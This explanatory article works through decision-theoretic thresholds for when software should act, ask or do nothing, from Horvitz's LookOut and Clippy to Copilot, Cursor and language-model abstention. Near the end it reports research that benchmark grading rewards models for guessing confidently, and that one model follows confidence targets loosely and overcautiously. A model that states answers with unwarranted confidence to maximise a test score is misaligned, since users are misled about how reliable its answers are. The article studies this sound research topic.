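# Act, ask or do nothing: expected-utility thresholds in mixed-initiative interfaces

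## LookOut and the decision it had to make

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software may take the next step towards the user's goal. A mail program that detects a proposed meeting and opens the calendar unasked has such an interface, unlike a spreadsheet that does nothing until someone clicks or types. Mixed-initiative software has to guess what its user wants, and some of the guesses will be wrong, so at each point it can act on the guess, ask the user first, or do nothing.

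In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to decide whether software should act, ask or do nothing. His 1999 conference paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described his test case, LookOut, an add-on to the mail and calendar program Microsoft Outlook that examined each message the user opened and tried to help with scheduling. The paper grew out of an argument over whether software should guess what users want.

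### Control or delegation

Shneiderman and Maes debated direct manipulation versus interface agents at two conferences, in January and March 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In such an interface, the user points at visible objects, works in small reversible steps and sees each result at once. His FilmFinder, for example, plotted 1,500 films as dots by year and popularity, and the user moved sliders to filter them. Shneiderman wanted people to understand the display and feel in control of it, because he believed they would not otherwise take responsibility for their actions. He also doubted that an agent could replace a person looking at the data. When his group plotted the cases of about 4,700 young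 offenders, they saw unexpected lines that looked like a bug but turned out to represent drug raids, each of which had brought in many people on one day. He thought it would have been hard to program an agent to anticipate this pattern.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, which are programs that learn a user's habits and interests, take the initiative, and keep running while the user does something else. She said that direct manipulation suited an older kind of computer, on which every file stayed where its owner had put it. The web changed all the time and nobody had organised it, the typical user was no longer a professional, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She said that overloaded people delegate even tasks they could do themselves.

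An accident at the March debate illustrates the disagreement. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was using that camera to photograph the event, without knowing that it focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. It focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were useless. Shneiderman concluded that it takes some knowledge to use an agent well. The photographer also had no chance to correct the focus, because he didn't find out about the problem until later.

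Horvitz took neither side and proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation, so that either the software or the user could start a job and the user could stop it or finish it by hand. He thought agents had failed because they guessed badly at people's goals, took too little account of the consequences of wrong actions, acted at bad moments, and gave users too few ways to steer or correct them. Designers can work on all of these faults. He also partly agreed with Shneiderman, warning against building complicated reasoning machinery to patch up a poor design.

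He set out twelve design principles for doing this, and five of them bear on the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing:

- The software should treat the user's goal as uncertain, and reason explicitly about that uncertainty.
- It should weigh the benefits of an action against its costs, given how likely the user is to want it.
- Where the uncertainty matters, it should ask, while counting the cost of bothering someone needlessly.
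- Its mistakes should be cheap, so that a user can wave away an unwanted offer or simply let it lapse.
- When it is unsure, it should do less, and do that part correctly.

This may not fully answer Shneiderman. LookOut's users make the final decision on every appointment, which addresses much of the worry about responsibility. Predictability is harder to address, because software that opens a window for some messages and not others, based on a probability the user never sees, is less predictable than a button.

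### One email through LookOut

Suppose Bob sends a message: "How about lunch on Thursday?" This example comes from Horvitz's patent on the method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action* (2003), filed in April 1999.

When the user opens the message, LookOut reads its header, subject and body. From these it estimates the goal probability, *p*, which is the probability that the user wants a particular service, in this case to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz writes this as p(G|E), the probability of goal G given evidence E. Bob's message should score high, as should an announcement that the next departmental meeting is at 5 p.m. on October 23. A note wishing Bob luck with his new venture should score low. The sender and recipients are also evidence. Horvitz notes that a message addressed to the user alone is typically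 a better sign than one sent to a large group, and that a note about a meeting from the user's manager may count for more than one from somebody else.

LookOut then does nothing if *p* is low, asks the user if *p* is in between, and goes ahead with the scheduling if *p* is high. Two cut-off probabilities separate these cases. The software can compute them from how good or bad each outcome would be, or the user can set them directly.

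LookOut runs a second analysis, to work out when the meeting is, only if it acts or the user accepts its offer. It interprets dates relative to the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email means today. It also has rules for vaguer expressions, such as "later in the week" or "grab lunch". For Bob's message, it opens the calendar at Thursday and fills in an entry at noon, "Lunch with Bob". The user checks the entry, corrects any mistakes and saves it.

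Without LookOut, the user would have had to open the calendar, find the day, and type in the time and subject. LookOut saves only those few clicks and keystrokes, so a needless interruption doesn't have to be very disruptive to outweigh the benefit.

When a message gives no clear time, LookOut shows the week or month that fits best and lets the user take over. This applies the principle of doing less when unsure. Horvitz points out that even a wrong guess tends to leave the user at roughly the right place in the calendar.

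The estimate of *p* comes from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort documents into categories. LookOut's was a linear support vector machine, in a version developed by Horvitz's colleague John Platt. This type of classifier gives each word or phrase a weight and adds up the weights of those that occur in a message. Besides single words, LookOut's designers also supplied phrases that often signal a meeting, such as "let's meet". The classifier sets the boundary between the two categories so that the gap between them is as wide as possible. The further a message falls on the scheduling side of the boundary, the closer its probability is to 1.

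The initial training set held about 1,000 messages, 500 relevant to the calendar and 500 not. That is small by present standards, and few real inboxes split evenly between the two kinds, which affects how much to trust the resulting probabilities.

After installation, LookOut continued to learn from what its user did with each message. If the user opened the calendar or a scheduling tool within a set time of reading a message, the software stored that message as an example of a relevant one. It then retrained itself on a schedule that the user could choose. Microsoft Research's page on *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* calls this "streaming supervision". Nobody has to label messages by hand, but the automatic labels record what users did, which may differ from what they wanted. A user who means to schedule a lunch after finishing something else may look just like a user who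 doesn't care about it.

In manual mode, LookOut acted only when the user clicked its icon, but it could put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would have acted on its own. This let a cautious user check LookOut's decisions for a while before relying on them. In the basic automated mode, it opened and filled in Outlook's windows and displayed its questions in ordinary dialog boxes.

In the third mode, LookOut used an animated character that asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment and listened for "yeah", "do it", "nah" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, the character waited for a time that depended on *p*, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler. The modes changed how LookOut presented itself and whether it could step in at all, but in both automated modes it still had to choose among the same three responses.

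### Probability, utility and expected utility

The size of the possible gain and loss matters as much as their likelihood, so LookOut should not act every time the user probably wants the service. For the same reason, people sometimes carry an umbrella on a day that will probably stay dry.

Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is, so rain has a probability of 0.3 and a dry day 0.7. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person concerned, here also from 0 to 1. A dry day without an umbrella is the best outcome and gets 1, while getting soaked gets 0. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a minor nuisance and gets, say, 0.8, and walking through rain under one gets 0.7.

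The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome. With two possible outcomes, one of probability *p*, it is

expected utility = *p* × (utility if it happens) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if it does not).

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77, and leaving it at home has one of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. Taking it is therefore the better choice, even though rain is unlikely. If the chance of rain drops to 10% and the utilities stay the same, taking it comes to 0.79 and leaving it to 0.90, so leaving it is better. The better choice changes at some probability between 10% and 30%.

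LookOut's problem has the same form, with the user's wish to schedule something in place of the rain and the calendar window in place of the umbrella. If LookOut acts, it either helps a user who wanted to schedule something or interrupts one who didn't. If it does nothing, it either leaves that wish unmet or lets a user who had no such wish keep reading undisturbed. Each of these four outcomes has a utility. Asking adds two more outcomes, since the user may or may not want the service. Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility for the user.

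The three-way rule follows from decision theory once the probabilities and utilities are set, but whether it served people well is an empirical question. The 1999 paper includes timing data from several users on how long people like to read a message before help arrives, but it reports no user trial of the rule. For instance, Horvitz did not compare it with a version of LookOut that always asked, or with one that waited for a click. He supports the rule with the theoretical argument and a working prototype.

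### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

The idea of using expected utility to decide when to help predates LookOut and goes back to Lumiere, a Microsoft Research project that began in 1993. *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the project as a way of using probability and utility to assist people with software.

The team first tested how well human experts could work out what users were trying to do. They gave people tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see the screen but did not know the tasks. The experts could infer the users' goals, but they found it hard and were usually unsure.

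Bad advice did more damage than one might expect, because users took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more of the same. With practice they grew more reluctant to step in and began to phrase their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do this, then do that"). The study is decent evidence for two assumptions of the expected-utility rule, that even a skilled observer will often be unsure of the user's goal and that an unwanted intervention does real harm, though Horvitz and colleagues do not present it as a test of any decision rule.

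They then built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 kinds of problem. It tracked the user's actions, such as searching through several menus and then pausing, and fed them into a Bayesian network, a model that updates linked probabilities as evidence comes in. One output was the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When this passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with suggestions. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology. It also had a slider, which the team called a volume control, for choosing more or less interruption. The team also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing benefits against drawbacks. LookOut added the option of asking users about their goals, which the prototype lacked.

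In January 1997, Microsoft released a descendant of Lumiere as the Office Assistant in Office 97. Its default character, an animated paperclip that people came to call Clippy, became a byword for unwanted help. First-hand accounts don't support the conclusion that Microsoft had tried decision-theoretic assistance on the public and that the public had hated it.

The Assistant used a simplified version of Lumiere's method of inferring what a user might need. It covered far more goals, up to thousands in each program, but it considered only the latest few actions and kept no lasting profile of the user. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the product did not use Lumiere's automatic offers of help, whether based on the likelihood of need or on expected utility, and users saw the results of the inference only when they asked for them. On his web page about the project, *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz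 writes that the paperclip appeared uninvited because the Office team had added a fairly simple rule-based system to bring it forward with tips. When the researchers heard of the plan, they worried that it would distract people.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, gives the product team's side in his memoir *Hardcore Software*. He thinks the mistake was a single trigger that offered help with writing a letter when a user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. That fits Horvitz's description of a fixed rule, applied without estimating whether the particular user wanted help or weighing the disruption of an interruption.

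Sinofsky and the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian work disagree about the underlying technology. Sinofsky recalls with some pain that the researcher later told *The Economist* that the trouble was too little use of that work. Sinofsky himself thinks the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time", because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. Both could be right. Sinofsky's complaint is evidence against the estimates of what users needed, which shipped in reduced form. The expected-utility rule for deciding when to step in never shipped, so Clippy's reputation is not evidence for or against it.

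LookOut's service is now an ordinary product feature. In March 2025 Google (2025) announced that Gemini, its AI model, would detect calendar-related content in emails opened in Gmail on the web and show an "Add to calendar" button. Google brought the feature to Android and iOS that August. Clicking the button adds the event and opens a panel to confirm it, but the user still has to invite any other guests by hand. In LookOut's terms the button is a question, and it causes very little disruption because a reader who doesn't want it can ignore it. Google does not explain how it balances the risk of showing a needless button against the risk of a missed appointment.

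## The threshold between acting and doing nothing

The arithmetic is simplest if LookOut can only act or do nothing, so we leave asking for later. There are then four possible outcomes, depending on whether LookOut opens the calendar and whether the user wants it to.

### Four outcomes and two lines

Horvitz's paper has symbols for the four utilities but no values, so here is an invented set, which will also serve for later calculations.

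| | User has the goal | User lacks the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The best outcome is that the calendar opens, already filled in, for a user who wanted it. The worst is that it opens over a message the user is still reading and doesn't want to schedule. If the user wanted help and got none, the utility is 0.4, because the user can still make the entry by hand. If the user didn't want help and keeps reading undisturbed, the utility is 0.8.

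The expected utility of acting is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

and that of doing nothing is

*p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.4 × *p*.

On a graph with *p* along the bottom, the expected utilities of acting and doing nothing are both straight lines. As the goal becomes more likely, the line for acting rises from 0 to 1 and the line for doing nothing falls from 0.8 to 0.4. They cross where *p* = 0.8 − 0.4 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.571. This is the action threshold, which Horvitz writes as p*. LookOut should act above it and do nothing below it.

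If Bob's message scores 0.9, acting has an expected utility of 0.90 and doing nothing 0.44, so LookOut should open the calendar. A vaguer message, such as "We must have lunch some time", might score 0.5. Acting then has an expected utility of 0.50 and doing nothing 0.60, so LookOut should do nothing, even though there is an even chance that the user wants the calendar.

The general formula needs only two differences between utilities. The benefit of wanted action, B, is what the user gains if LookOut acts instead of doing nothing when the user has the goal, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The cost of unwanted action, C, is what the user loses if LookOut acts instead of doing nothing when the user lacks the goal, here 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Acting has the higher expected utility when

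*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C.

At the threshold the two sides are equal, and solving for *p* gives

p* = C / (B + C).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 0.571 again. In the umbrella example, carrying an umbrella raises utility by 0.7 in the rain and lowers it by 0.2 on a dry day, so it is worth carrying once the chance of rain passes 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 22%.

Only the ratio of B to C affects p*, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5. LookOut's threshold is above 0.5 only because, with these utilities, an unwanted window does more harm than a wanted one does good. The formula also assumes that B and C are both positive. If LookOut filled in entries so badly that even users who wanted its help did better by hand, B would be negative and LookOut should never act, however high the probability that the user had the goal.

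### How context moves the threshold

A window that is a nuisance at one moment can be harmless at another, so the utilities, and therefore the threshold, depend on the situation. Horvitz gives the direction of the change, but not the amount, for three cases: a user absorbed in other work, a larger screen and a user in a hurry. The table uses invented amounts for these changes and adds a fourth case, an easy way to undo.

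| Situation | Utility that changes | B | C | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | none | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.571 |
| User absorbed in other work | unwanted action falls from 0 to −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.667 |
| Larger screen | unwanted action rises from 0 to 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| User in a hurry | missed help falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.471 |
| One key undoes the action | unwanted action rises from 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.400 |

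An unwanted window does more harm when it breaks deep concentration, so LookOut should require stronger evidence before it opens one. The utility of −0.4 falls outside the original scale of 0 to 1, but rescaling all four utilities to fit would shrink B and C in the same proportion and leave the threshold unchanged. On a larger screen, the calendar is less likely to cover what the user is looking at, so C falls and LookOut can act on weaker evidence.

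Horvitz argues that going without help is worse for a user in a hurry, which raises B and lowers the threshold. But a hurried user presumably also has less patience with an unwanted window, which would raise C. In the table, hurry raises B by half, from 0.6 to 0.9. If it also raised C by half, from 0.8 to 1.2, the threshold would return to 0.571. Hurry therefore lowers the threshold only if it raises B proportionally more than C.

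Designers have more control over how easily users can undo an action than over users' moods. If a single key closes the calendar and returns the user to the same line of the message, an unwanted action might do half as much harm as before, which would lower the threshold to 0.4. Making actions easier to undo therefore lets the software help more often without a better classifier. LookOut already did this to some extent by leaving the user to save each entry, so a wrong guess put nothing in the calendar. A version that automatically sent Bob a reply accepting his invitation would have a much larger C, because the user couldn't unsend a reply that Bob had read.

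Undo only helps people who notice an error in time, which the photographer at the 1997 debate did not. For errors noticed too late, C stays high even if the interface has an undo button.

### Where the numbers come from

LookOut came with default utilities, so it worked without setup. Users could replace these with their own, and LookOut would compute new thresholds from them. Users could also set the thresholds directly, one for acting and one for asking.

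Setting a threshold directly is the easiest for most people, but it commits them to more than they may realise. Turning the formula round gives

C / B = p* / (1 − p*).

A user who sets LookOut to act only when the probability that they want help is at least 90% is implicitly treating an unwanted calendar window as nine times as bad as a missed chance to help, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At 99%, the unwanted window is 99 times as bad. At 25%, the missed chance is three times as bad as the unwanted window. Horvitz notes that any threshold set by hand implies an expected-utility model. Users can check their threshold against the ratio it implies. Anyone who finds "nine times as bad" absurd for a window that closes with one click should choose a lower threshold.

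A hand-set threshold also stays the same when the situation changes, whereas software that works from utilities can adjust them for a larger screen or a busier user. The threshold determines only the ratio of C to B, not their sizes, which matter once the software can also ask the user.

When utilities depend on the user's situation, a system soon needs many of them. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) described the Notification Platform, a prototype that decided whether, when and how to pass on emails, instant messages and news. Its model of attention had about 15 states, such as concentrated work alone or a conversation in the office. A user's profile held a cost of disruption for each kind of alert in each state. A silent thumbnail and a full-size display with a loud sound counted as different alerts. Because few people would fill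 in such a table themselves, the system supplied default costs and let users adjust them with sliders.

The prototype expressed the value of each alert, minus the cost of disruption, in dollars. In the team's published example, two instant messages were worth an interruption and the other messages were "in the red". Using dollars helps people recognise a silly answer. Most of us would know if a program had overpriced a glance at a news headline, but few could say whether the glance should have a utility of 0.4 or 0.5.

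### False alarms and misses in a meeting assistant

All these methods rely on people's judgement of how bad each outcome is, or on a designer's guess at that judgement. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, instead let people experience the two kinds of mistake and then asked what they thought of the software. Their test case, which closely resembled LookOut, was a mock Outlook inbox with a Scheduling Assistant that highlighted any sentence it classified as a meeting request. Users could click the highlight for a shortcut to add the meeting to their calendar. Without a highlight, they had to enter the date and time by hand.

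Each participant dealt with 20 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, with an assistant that classified 10 of them correctly. On the other 10, one version of the assistant made 8 false alarms, highlighting messages that contained no request, and 2 misses, while the other made 2 false alarms and 8 misses. Kocielnik and colleagues expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, as practitioners generally believed they would.

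They recruited 400 people on an internal crowdsourcing platform and analysed the answers of the 325 who passed the attention checks. Contrary to the prediction, participants rated the version with many false alarms as more acceptable than the version with many misses. The scores were 5.65 and 5.12 on a seven-point scale that averaged questions about such things as helpfulness, annoyance and willingness to use the assistant. Participants also thought the version with many false alarms was more accurate, estimating its accuracy at about 71% and the other version's at 58%, although both were 50% accurate.

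The threshold formula gives a rough way to interpret this preference. If the harm from mistakes adds up, the total is 8C + 2B for 8 false alarms and 2 misses, and 2C + 8B for 2 false alarms and 8 misses. The first total is smaller only if C is less than B, which puts the threshold below 0.5. The utilities in the running example imply the opposite preference, because they give a total harm of 7.6 for the version with many false alarms and 6.4 for the one with many misses. But those utilities are for a window that opens on top of the message, and a highlight is much easier to ignore.

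Kocielnik and colleagues explain their result in the same way. A user can ignore a wrong highlight after a glance, but after a miss has to read more carefully and then schedule by hand. This is a hypothesis, which their experiment cannot confirm because they did not vary how hard it was to recover from each mistake.

The counts imply that 7 of the 20 emails contained a real request in the version with many false alarms, compared with 13 in the version with many misses. People with the second version therefore had nearly twice as many meetings to schedule, which may partly explain their lower opinion of it. All participants were also told to handle every message correctly, in a session of about ten minutes. They could not overlook a miss, as a busy person might with real mail, and they had little time to get tired of false alarms.

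The researchers confine the lesson to casual assistants whose users make the final decision. They contrast the meeting assistant with a film recommender, whose users notice bad suggestions but not the good films it fails to suggest. There is little evidence elsewhere. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a paper on how people perceive classifiers' mistakes, notes that researchers had argued, but not shown, that users generally accept false alarms less readily than misses.

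Kocielnik and colleagues also tried letting people set the threshold. Some participants got a slider that ran from fewer detections, with some requests missed, to more detections, with more needless highlights. In a preliminary study, 87% of the people who had the slider moved it, and they felt more in control than people without one. In the main experiment, acceptance of the version with many misses fell by 0.81 points on average after use, but by only 0.17 among people who had first seen the slider. These groups were small, with 23 and 18 people. Each assistant also kept its assigned error rates during the task, so the slider improved people's opinion of the software without improving its decisions, and the results don't show that people set the threshold well.

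### Putting code suggestions in seconds

Programmers now face LookOut's problem many times an hour. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, shows suggested code in grey when the programmer pauses, and the programmer either accepts it with a key or types on. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, a team that included Horvitz, replaced his scale from 0 to 1 with the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion takes the place of acting, and the probability that the programmer accepts it takes the place of *p*. Their threshold is

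The threshold for showing a code suggestion is (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit an accepted suggestion).

This is equivalent to C / (B + C), where C is the time wasted by a rejected suggestion and B is the time saved by an accepted one. Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check, the code would take 20 seconds to write by hand, and an accepted suggestion needs 5 seconds of editing. Then C is 3 seconds and B is 20 − 5 − 3 = 12 seconds. The threshold is 3 / (12 + 3), or 20%, so Copilot should show the suggestion if the programmer is more than 20% likely to accept it.

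Seconds are an attractive unit because software can log them, but the team could not make the full formula work. Their best model for predicting how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion explained only about 13% of the variation, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. So they predicted only the chance of acceptance and chose cut-offs that met a condition, for example that programmers would have rejected at least 95% of the suggestions the system hid. This is close to setting the threshold by hand rather than deriving it from estimated times.

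Mozannar and colleagues tested their method for hiding suggestions that programmers would probably reject on two weeks of records from 535 people at Microsoft who programmed in Python. Copilot had shown them 168,807 suggestions, and they had accepted about a fifth. On held-out data, the method could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. If allowed a few more mistakes, it could have hidden 52.9%, of which they had rejected 91.3%. The test was retrospective, so it doesn't show that programmers would have got more done with the filter on. Mozannar and colleagues add that a rejected suggestion may still have given someone an idea.

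A smaller data set supports Horvitz's point about context. In earlier work, the team asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they were doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. With these labels, a model correctly predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them. Copilot's records do not contain this information, since a pause in typing looks the same whether the programmer is stuck or reading documentation.

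Measuring interruptions only by the time they take may also miss some of the burden on users. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people were more productive with a coding assistant that chose when to interrupt than with one that waited for requests, but preferred it only when it interrupted infrequently.

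The makers of Cursor, a code editor with a similar feature, built the threshold into the model's training. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how they did this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn higher rewards. In its simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing no suggestion. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing none when 0.75 × *p* is greater than 0.25 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 25%. Here B is 0.75 and C is 0.25. The engineers chose the threshold first and then set the rewards to produce it.

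The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions probably barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). This suggests that most of the suggestions that disappeared were unwanted. Jackson and colleagues also mention an older Copilot filter that skipped any suggestion scoring below 15%. If that score was the chance of acceptance, as they guess, the threshold implies that a missed suggestion is nearly six times as bad as an unwanted one. Thresholds of 15% and 25% are far below the running example's 57%, as one would expect when users can ignore a suggestion by typing on.

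B varies between suggestions, since accepting a whole function saves more than accepting a closing bracket, but a single threshold on acceptance treats B as constant. Mozannar and colleagues showed the problem this causes when the likelihood of acceptance also decides which suggestion to show. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each off at every possible point, and had a model pick the fragment that programmers seemed most likely to accept. When the model already had the first line or more of the solution, its choice fell within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of a word).

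GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company had tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size.

Other recent work returns to explicit costs. *PRISM* (2026) presents a method for assistants that offer help unprompted. The threshold depends on how likely the user is to need help and on the relative costs of false alarms and misses, which somebody still has to supply. The method gave fewer false alarms than a fixed threshold while catching the same share of cases where help was due.

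### Chow's rule and confidence targets

The formula is older than LookOut and has uses beyond interfaces. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should leave an input unclassified. For instance, a machine that sorts letters by postcode can pass a badly written envelope to a clerk instead of guessing.

Suppose a correct classification costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and a rejection costs *r*, between 0 and 1. If the machine gives its best guess a probability of *q*, guessing has an expected cost of 1 − *q*, so the machine should guess when *q* is greater than 1 − *r* and reject otherwise. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule this way. If the clerk's time costs a tenth as much as a misdirected letter, the machine should guess only when it is more than 90% sure. Compared with rejecting, a correct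 guess saves *r* and a wrong one costs an extra 1 − *r*. Using these as B and C in C / (B + C) gives the same threshold, 1 − *r*.

In LookOut, doing nothing is good for a user who lacks the goal and bad for one who has it, whereas rejecting a postcode has the same cost whatever the postcode was. This difference doesn't affect the threshold, which depends only on how acting compares with not acting in each case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule that allows some errors to be worse than others. The system rejects a case when even the best available answer has an expected loss greater than the cost of rejection.

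Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it is no longer the best rule when they contain errors. However, the probabilities only need to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this to avoid estimating probabilities, by training yes-or-no classifiers for that threshold. These classifiers must be retrained if the costs change.

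Language models face the same choice when they can either answer a question or say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests encourage models to guess when they are unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer then scores no lower than "I don't know", so C is zero, the threshold is zero, and a model gets its highest expected score by always guessing.

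They propose putting a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. That penalty is the cost ratio from earlier, p* / (1 − p*), with B set to 1. A target of 50% goes with a penalty of 1 point and a target of 90% with 9 points, the same nine to one as for the cautious LookOut user. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

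Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect the harm it does in real use. They consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and its users. So they settle for targets that are stated openly, though they may be arbitrary. A model can then adapt to each target, and a tester can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and error rates across targets. Setting penalties was easier in LookOut, which served one person at one task and could let that person decide how much mistakes mattered.

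Training raises the same issue as testing, because a model trained with a fixed penalty for wrong answers learns only the threshold that goes with that penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that some developers have therefore trained a separate model for each penalty, and it describes a way to train a single model that can follow different targets.

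Without such training, a model may follow a stated target only loosely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models. With no target in its instructions, the model became more likely to answer than to abstain once its confidence passed 38.6%, as though a wrong answer were about 0.63 times as bad as a right one was good. When the researchers gave it a target, it put too little weight on its own confidence. For each percentage point they raised the target, the model needed about 1.5 points more confidence to be as willing to answer as before, which made it somewhat too cautious.

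## Adding a question: two thresholds

With only two options, LookOut should do nothing about the vague "We must have lunch some time", which scored 0.5. Half the users who receive such a message then miss out on help they wanted. Letting LookOut ask users whether they want help adds a third line to the graph and replaces the single threshold with two.

### The third line

Horvitz calls this option "dialog". He expects that most people who don't want a service would rather be asked about it than have it start unasked, and that most people who do want it would rather get it without being asked first. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 if the user has the goal and 0.7 if the user doesn't.

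| | User has the goal | User lacks the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The expected utility of asking is

*p* × 0.9 + (1 − *p*) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.2 × *p*.

The line for asking crosses the one for doing nothing where 0.7 + 0.2 × *p* = 0.8 − 0.4 × *p*, at *p* = 0.167. It crosses the one for acting where 0.7 + 0.2 × *p* = *p*, at *p* = 0.875. LookOut should do nothing below 0.167, act above 0.875, and ask in between. It should now ask about the vague message, because at *p* = 0.5 asking has an expected utility of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for doing nothing and 0.50 for acting. For Bob's message, at *p* = 0.9, LookOut should still open the calendar, but acting is only slightly better than asking (0.90 compared with 0.88).

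Both thresholds follow from the same algebra as p*, applied to a different pair of options. Write u(D,G) for the utility of asking a user who has the goal, with A for acting, ¬A for doing nothing and ¬G for lacking the goal. Then

lower threshold = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)])

upper threshold = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]).

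In each formula, the numerator is the utility that a user without the goal loses when LookOut takes the more active of the two options. The second bracketed term in the denominator is the utility that a user with the goal gains from the same choice. The lower threshold is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), and the upper one is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1).

Horvitz treats the two utilities of asking as fixed numbers. He does not model what the user answers or what LookOut does next, so the 0.9 has to cover the nuisance of the question, the chance of a misunderstanding and the value of the calendar that opens after a "yes". If LookOut became better at filling in appointments, someone would have to raise the 0.9 by hand.

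### What a correct answer is worth

The simplest model of the answer assumes that the user replies immediately and correctly, and that LookOut then does what the user wants. Asking lowers the user's utility by *c* whatever the answer, so the utility is 1 − *c* if the user has the goal and 0.8 − *c* if not. When *c* is 0.1, this gives the values of 0.9 and 0.7 in the table.

Compared with doing nothing, asking always costs *c* and gains B if the user has the goal. It is better when *p* × B is greater than *c*, or

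*p* > *c* / B.

Compared with acting, asking again costs *c*, but it spares a user who lacks the goal the loss of C. It is better when (1 − *p*) × C is greater than *c*, or

*p* < 1 − *c* / C.

With B = 0.6 and C = 0.8, the thresholds are again 0.167 and 0.875. C does not affect the lower threshold, because a user who says "no" to the question never sees the unwanted window. The upper threshold does not depend on B, because a user who wants the service gets it whether the system asks first or acts immediately.

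The sizes of B and C now matter as well as their ratio. Doubling both leaves p* at 0.571 but moves the lower threshold down to 0.083 and the upper one up to 0.938. When more is at stake, the same small nuisance of a question is worth accepting over a wider range of probabilities.

Users who set both thresholds by hand therefore imply how bad they consider a question compared with each kind of mistake. If someone chooses 20% for asking and 90% for acting, *c* / B is 0.2 and *c* / C is 0.1. On this model, a missed chance to help is five times as bad as a question, and an unwanted window is ten times as bad.

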